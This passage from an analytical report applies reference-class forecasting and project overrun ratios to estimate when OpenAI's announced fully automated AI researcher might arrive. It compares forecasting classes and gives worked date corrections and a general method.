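| Machine learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| Fixing software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
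| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.3 |

Forecasters were far too cautious on cybersecurity, computer use and revenue. Their revenue error looks larger than it was because the survey gave an out-of-date starting value. Epoch AI estimates that tripling the correct value would have produced a forecast of $19.2 billion, still far below the outcome. The forecasters also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

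The forecasters overestimated public concern. The median forecaster expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did. The forecasters also expected SWE-bench Verified scores to keep rising quickly towards the maximum, which did not happen.

The survey respondents were unusually likely to expect rapid progress. Half thought that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030, and most had found the survey through the AI Digest. Yet their test-score predictions were not consistently too high, as they should have been if enthusiasm alone made forecasts too early. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

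The survey is weaker evidence about a lab's own plans. Its forecasters were predicting test scores one year ahead, where a trend is often a good guide, rather than how long their own work would take. In Buehler's experiments, observers did not share the planners' optimism.

### How the classes compare

Self-driving cars arguably resemble a lab's plan for a fully automated researcher more closely than business software does, since both involve companies trying to make AI work reliably without people. But four famous promises are not enough to establish a typical ratio, while software surveys cover many ordinary projects. The fifth premise is therefore too strong. It is reasonable to base the size of a correction on software projects, while allowing for much longer delays and for abandonment because of the record of self-driving cars.

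Forecasts about the whole field need a different comparison. Recent forecasts that have been graded for accuracy are the closest in subject and method, and they support at most a small correction.

| Class | Typical error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI programmes | No reliable ratio; reaching the Fifth Generation's conversational goal took about 4 times as long as planned | Only two cases, with old methods and vague goals |
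| Long-range predictions of human-level AI | 4.0 for Simon's narrower chess forecast; perhaps 1.1 to 2.7 for the 1972 survey median | Most predictions are unresolved, and the boldest are the best known |
| Self-driving cars | 1.6 to more than 3.7, with one project abandoned before launch | A few famous failures, in a field where safety standards are much higher |
| Ambitious research goals | No ratio; gives a probability of success | Leaves out evidence of recent progress |
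| AI 2027 | About 1.5 in February 2026 and 1.3 in August | The forecasters graded themselves, and the scenario followed their most likely date, not their median |
| Survey forecasts for 2025 | No consistent bias on test scores; revenue far too low | Forecasts only one year ahead, by people not doing the work |

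## Correcting a stated date: a worked calculation

Applying an overrun ratio to OpenAI's March 2028 date takes one multiplication. Our confidence in the result should depend partly on how well reference-class forecasting has worked for the planners who already use it.

### How planners choose the size of a correction

Planners call the percentage they add to an estimate an uplift. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) sets out uplifts for the British Department for Transport that depend on how much risk of an overrun the client will accept. For roads, Flyvbjerg used the costs of 172 finished projects, 80 per cent of which ran over by no more than 32 per cent. A client building a road estimated at £100 million therefore sets aside £132 million for an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget, or £115 million for an even chance.

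Greater certainty of staying within budget can require a much larger budget. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) ranks past hydroelectric projects by cost overrun. An uplift of 40 per cent on the estimated cost would have covered the overrun in 52 per cent of them, but 80 per cent certainty requires an uplift of 104 per cent.

The first recorded use of the British uplifts was for a tram line in Edinburgh in October 2004. Its promoters expected it to cost about £320 million, including a 25 per cent allowance for risk and optimism. Outside reviewers applied the uplifts to the cost without that allowance and got £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 per cent chance. They thought these figures were probably still too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at final approval and the tram was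 at an earlier stage.

The government also publishes uplifts for time. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* gives a range of 10 to 54 per cent for a category that covers software and "leading edge" projects. Planners start at the top of the range and move down only as they deal with the known causes of delay. In the Treasury's example, an unusual building is expected to take 28 months, and the full uplift for unusual buildings raises the estimate to 38.9 months. Dealing with about a quarter of the causes lowers the estimate to 36.3 months.

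The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that such reductions can reintroduce optimism when planners call their project less risky than others without objective evidence. The Treasury wants someone independent to verify the evidence before any reduction.

### Whether corrected forecasts are more accurate

In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) used data from real projects to compare the method with two common alternatives. Monte Carlo simulation runs through a plan many times on a computer, randomly varying the task times. Earned value management predicts the finish from progress so far. Reference-class forecasting did best for both cost and time.

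The consultancy Oxford Global Projects reviewed this and other tests in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). Batselier and Vanhoucke's data covered 56 construction projects, and the best cost forecasts were based on earlier projects at the same company. The equivalent reference class for OpenAI would be its own past dates, which are too few to use alone.

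Another team derived uplifts from three quarters of a set of 420 Turkish building projects and tested them on the rest. The corrected cost forecasts were more accurate than the original ones. This is a fair test because the uplifts came from different projects.

Other results are weaker or less favourable. Two studies of offshore wind farms recommended adding 30 per cent to the schedule and found that this made finishing on time more likely. But any longer schedule is easier to meet, so the studies do not show that 30 per cent was the right amount. A study of 65 projects at a chemical company concluded that the method suits only large projects that closely resemble each other. A model based on the causes of past overruns did better than the method for infrastructure in Saudi Arabia.

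Oxford Global Projects has a stake in the method because its database grew out of Flyvbjerg's. The department asked independent academics to check the analysis. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, found it rigorous on the whole but could not repeat it because the data were confidential. They recommended testing the uplifts on projects left out of the calculation. Britain had by then used the method for more than 16 years, and they also recommended comparing the forecasts made since 2004 with actual costs.

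Some critics reject the theory behind such corrections. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked an influential 2002 study in which Flyvbjerg and two colleagues blamed transport cost overruns on optimism and deception. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, argued that the evidence for the planning fallacy in transport projects comes from flawed methods. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019), in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era*, replied that the critics had not answered earlier objections, and complained of statistical noise in the research.

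A forecaster does not need to know why projects run late. If they run late because clients keep changing what they want, past overruns still predict future ones, provided that AI labs change their plans about as often. Flaws in the data would matter more, because Flyvbjerg and his colleagues collected much of it. But the average delay in Oxford Global Projects' data on information technology (IT) is 28 per cent, close to the 22 and 23 per cent that other researchers found in earlier surveys.

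The method has therefore earned some trust for ordinary projects, mostly in construction and mostly for cost. None of these tests involved a research goal that might prove impossible.

### March 2028 at five overrun ratios

OpenAI announced its date on 28 October 2025, which allowed 29 months for what it then called a fully automated researcher. The corrected date is

28 October 2025 + (29 months × overrun ratio)

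| Overrun ratio | Where the ratio comes from | Months | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Median of 1,318 IT schedules worldwide | 29 | March 2028 |
| 1.3 | Average of the same schedules (1.28); the August 2026 grade for *AI 2027* | 37.7 | December 2028 |
| 1.5 | Median of 36 British IT schedules (1.51); the February 2026 grade for *AI 2027* | 43.5 | Mid-2029 |
| 1.8 | Average of the British schedules (1.78) | 52.2 | Early 2030 |
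| 2.0 | Average at Landmark Graphics | 58 | August 2030 |

The Treasury's range for software and leading-edge projects gives dates from June 2028 to July 2029. But the government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* recommends using that range only where planners have no better data.

The mean ratio for IT costs is also 1.8, but this is a coincidence. That ratio measures money rather than time, so it is no reason to prefer early 2030.

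The first two rows describe the same projects, but only the second changes the date. About half of the 1,318 projects finished on time or early, so a forecaster who wants a date with an even chance of being met should keep March 2028.

As with costs, someone who pays for many projects needs the mean rather than the median. Suppose a foundation supports ten projects, each planned to take 29 months, and pays each a monthly grant until it finishes. Using the median, it would budget for 290 monthly grants. At the mean ratio of 1.28, it would need about 371. Flyvbjerg had recommended the median for investors with many projects, reasoning that savings on some would offset overruns on others. De Reyck and colleagues recommend the mean, which is better advice when the overruns are much larger than the savings.

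Even the average of 1.28 is probably too low, because Oxford Global Projects left out the highest and lowest 5 per cent of results. De Reyck and colleagues objected that extreme outcomes are part of the risk.

The British figures are much worse, with about eight in ten projects late, compared with five in ten worldwide. But they cover only 36 projects, and OpenAI is not a British company. The worldwide figures are a better starting point, though the British ones show that some groups of projects do far worse.

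A single date also doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. Worldwide, 80 per cent of the IT projects had a ratio of 1.58 or less, which gives August 2029 for OpenAI. The equivalent British ratio is 2.40, which gives August 2031.

These percentages apply only if OpenAI eventually succeeds. If there is a 20 per cent chance that it never does, the worldwide figures give a 40 per cent chance of success by March 2028 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 64 per cent chance by August 2029 (0.8 × 0.8). The 20 per cent is a guess, since overrun records contain no such figure. The records also don't cover a deliberate slowdown like the one Kahn reports OpenAI's chief scientist has called for.

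Whether a late or an early percentile is more useful depends on what the reader wants to avoid. The Department for Transport typically plans for the 80th percentile of cost because it wants to avoid overspending. A government that wants safety rules in place before an automated researcher exists should plan around an early date, by which there is only, say, a 10 or 20 per cent chance that one has been built. That date could well be before March 2028.

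### When the clock starts

OpenAI was working on automated research before it announced a date. If the work started earlier, the planned period was longer, and the same ratio produces a longer delay:

delay = (overrun ratio − 1) × planned period

At a ratio of 1.5, each extra month in the planned period moves the corrected date half a month later.

| Clock starts | Planned period | Ratio 1.3 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2.0 |
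|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, a year before the announcement | 41 months | April 2029 | December 2029 | August 2031 |
| October 2025, the announcement | 29 months | December 2028 | Mid-2029 | August 2030 |
| September 2026, when OpenAI repeated the date | About 19 months | September 2028 | January 2029 | October 2029 |

An even earlier possible start is July 2023, when OpenAI first planned to build an automated alignment researcher. With that start, a ratio of 2.0 would give a corrected date at the end of 2032. At a ratio of 1.0, the corrected date is the same as the stated date, whichever start is used.

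The schedule should be measured from the same stage as in the projects that supplied the ratio. Oxford Global Projects counts from the day the client approved the project. For OpenAI, the equivalent would be the day it committed staff and computers to a plan with this date. Outsiders don't know when that was, so the announcement date is the best public substitute.

The last row makes sense only if OpenAI worked out a new estimate in September 2026. If it just repeated the old date, the calculation should still start from when OpenAI first gave that date.

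OpenAI's plan may also have been less detailed than the plan for an approved IT project. When Oxford Global Projects measured IT delays from earlier, rougher plans, the median was still zero and the average rose only from 28 to about 32 per cent, but the 80th percentile rose from 58 to 70 per cent. For OpenAI, this moves the date by which it has an 80 per cent chance of success from August to December 2029, again assuming it succeeds at all.

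### What the first milestone adds

OpenAI reported meeting its first goal, the research intern, on time in September 2026. This is some evidence that it plans better than most developers. To see how much, suppose there are only two kinds of planner. A reliable one has a 60 per cent chance of meeting a date like this, and a typical one has a 25 per cent chance. Someone who first thought OpenAI equally likely to be either should now put the chance that it is reliable at

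0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.25) ≈ 71 per cent

This changes the forecast for the second goal less than one might expect. If the same chances apply to March 2028, the chance of meeting it was 42.5 per cent before the intern arrived (halfway between 60 and 25). It is now

0.71 × 0.60 + 0.29 × 0.25 ≈ 50 per cent

The corrected date also moves only slightly. If reliable planners have an average ratio of 1.1 and typical ones 1.5, the expected ratio falls from 1.30 to about 1.22, which brings the date forward from December to October 2028.

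The result depends on the chances chosen for the first milestone:

| Situation | Reliable planner succeeds | Typical planner succeeds | Revised chance that OpenAI is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60% | 25% | 71% |
| Typical planners are on time half the time, as in the worldwide IT data | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| The first milestone was easy | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Either planner could almost certainly declare success | 95% | 95% | 50% |

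Meeting an easy milestone is weak evidence of good planning, because poor planners usually meet it too. The intern goal was almost certainly easier than the full researcher goal. OpenAI also defined the goal loosely and judged the result by its own measurements, which moves the case towards the last row. A revised chance of 55 to 60 per cent seems more reasonable than 71 per cent.

The British uplift rules support the same conclusion. Flyvbjerg allows a smaller uplift only for managers with evidence that they estimate significantly better than their colleagues did on past projects, and one milestone met on time is far from enough evidence of that.

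### If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher

Missing the date would undo much of the good impression. Starting from 71 per cent, the chance that OpenAI is a reliable planner would fall to

(0.71 × 0.40) ÷ (0.71 × 0.40 + 0.29 × 0.75) ≈ 56 per cent

A forecaster would also need a new date. The power law that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to IT schedules applies once a project has taken 1.08 times its planned length, which OpenAI's project would reach in early June 2028. From then on, if the project eventually finishes, its median total length is about 1.35 times the time already taken, and the mean is about 1.77 times.

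| Still unfinished in | Ratio so far | Median finish | Mean finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 1.08 | May 2029 | June 2030 |
| March 2029 | 1.41 | June 2030 | November 2031 |
| August 2030 | 2.0 | May 2032 | May 2034 |

The median remaining wait would grow with the delay, from 11 months in June 2028 to 20 months in August 2030.

Applying the cost overrun figures to schedules would give absurd dates. For a project still unfinished in August 2030, the power law for costs would put the mean finish in 2046. At the highest cost ratio in the data, about 280, a 29-month project would last about 680 years, but the company would cancel it long before then. Extreme cost overruns are possible partly because a company can hire more people or buy more computers without taking much longer.

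Even the schedule figures may not suit AI research. They imply that a late project's chance of finishing in any given month falls over time, from about 7 per cent in June 2028 to 4 per cent in August 2030. That is plausible for a business system with deep problems, but an AI lab's chances could improve with time, because its tools get better and it may learn what works from a rival's success. The table would then be too pessimistic. It would be too optimistic if OpenAI were waiting for an idea that nobody had yet had, or if OpenAI were likely to abandon the project.

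### The same calculation for any lab's date

Suppose a lab announces in January 2027 that by January 2028 its AI will run a drug-screening project without human help. A reader can correct the date in four steps.

1. **Fix the criterion.** Copy the lab's exact words on the day, then write down a test that an outsider could apply. Here the reader has to decide whether a scientist may step in when the equipment jams. If the wording allows both an easy and a hard version, make a forecast for each.
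2. **Fix the start.** Use the date when the lab committed itself to the project, if anyone outside knows it, and otherwise the announcement. Then try a start six months earlier. If this changes the answer a lot, report both results.
3. **Choose the class.** Do this before looking up its overrun ratio, and use records of time rather than cost. Similarity is a matter of judgement, and Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, interviewed 76 project managers to find out what it depends on. A reader without a better class can use the worldwide IT schedules, with a median ratio of 1.0 and an 80th percentile of 1.58.
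4. **Give the spread.** For a 12-month plan, those ratios mean January 2028 and August 2028. Then allow for failure. With a 15 per cent chance that the lab gives up, the chance of success is about 43 per cent by January and 68 per cent by August.
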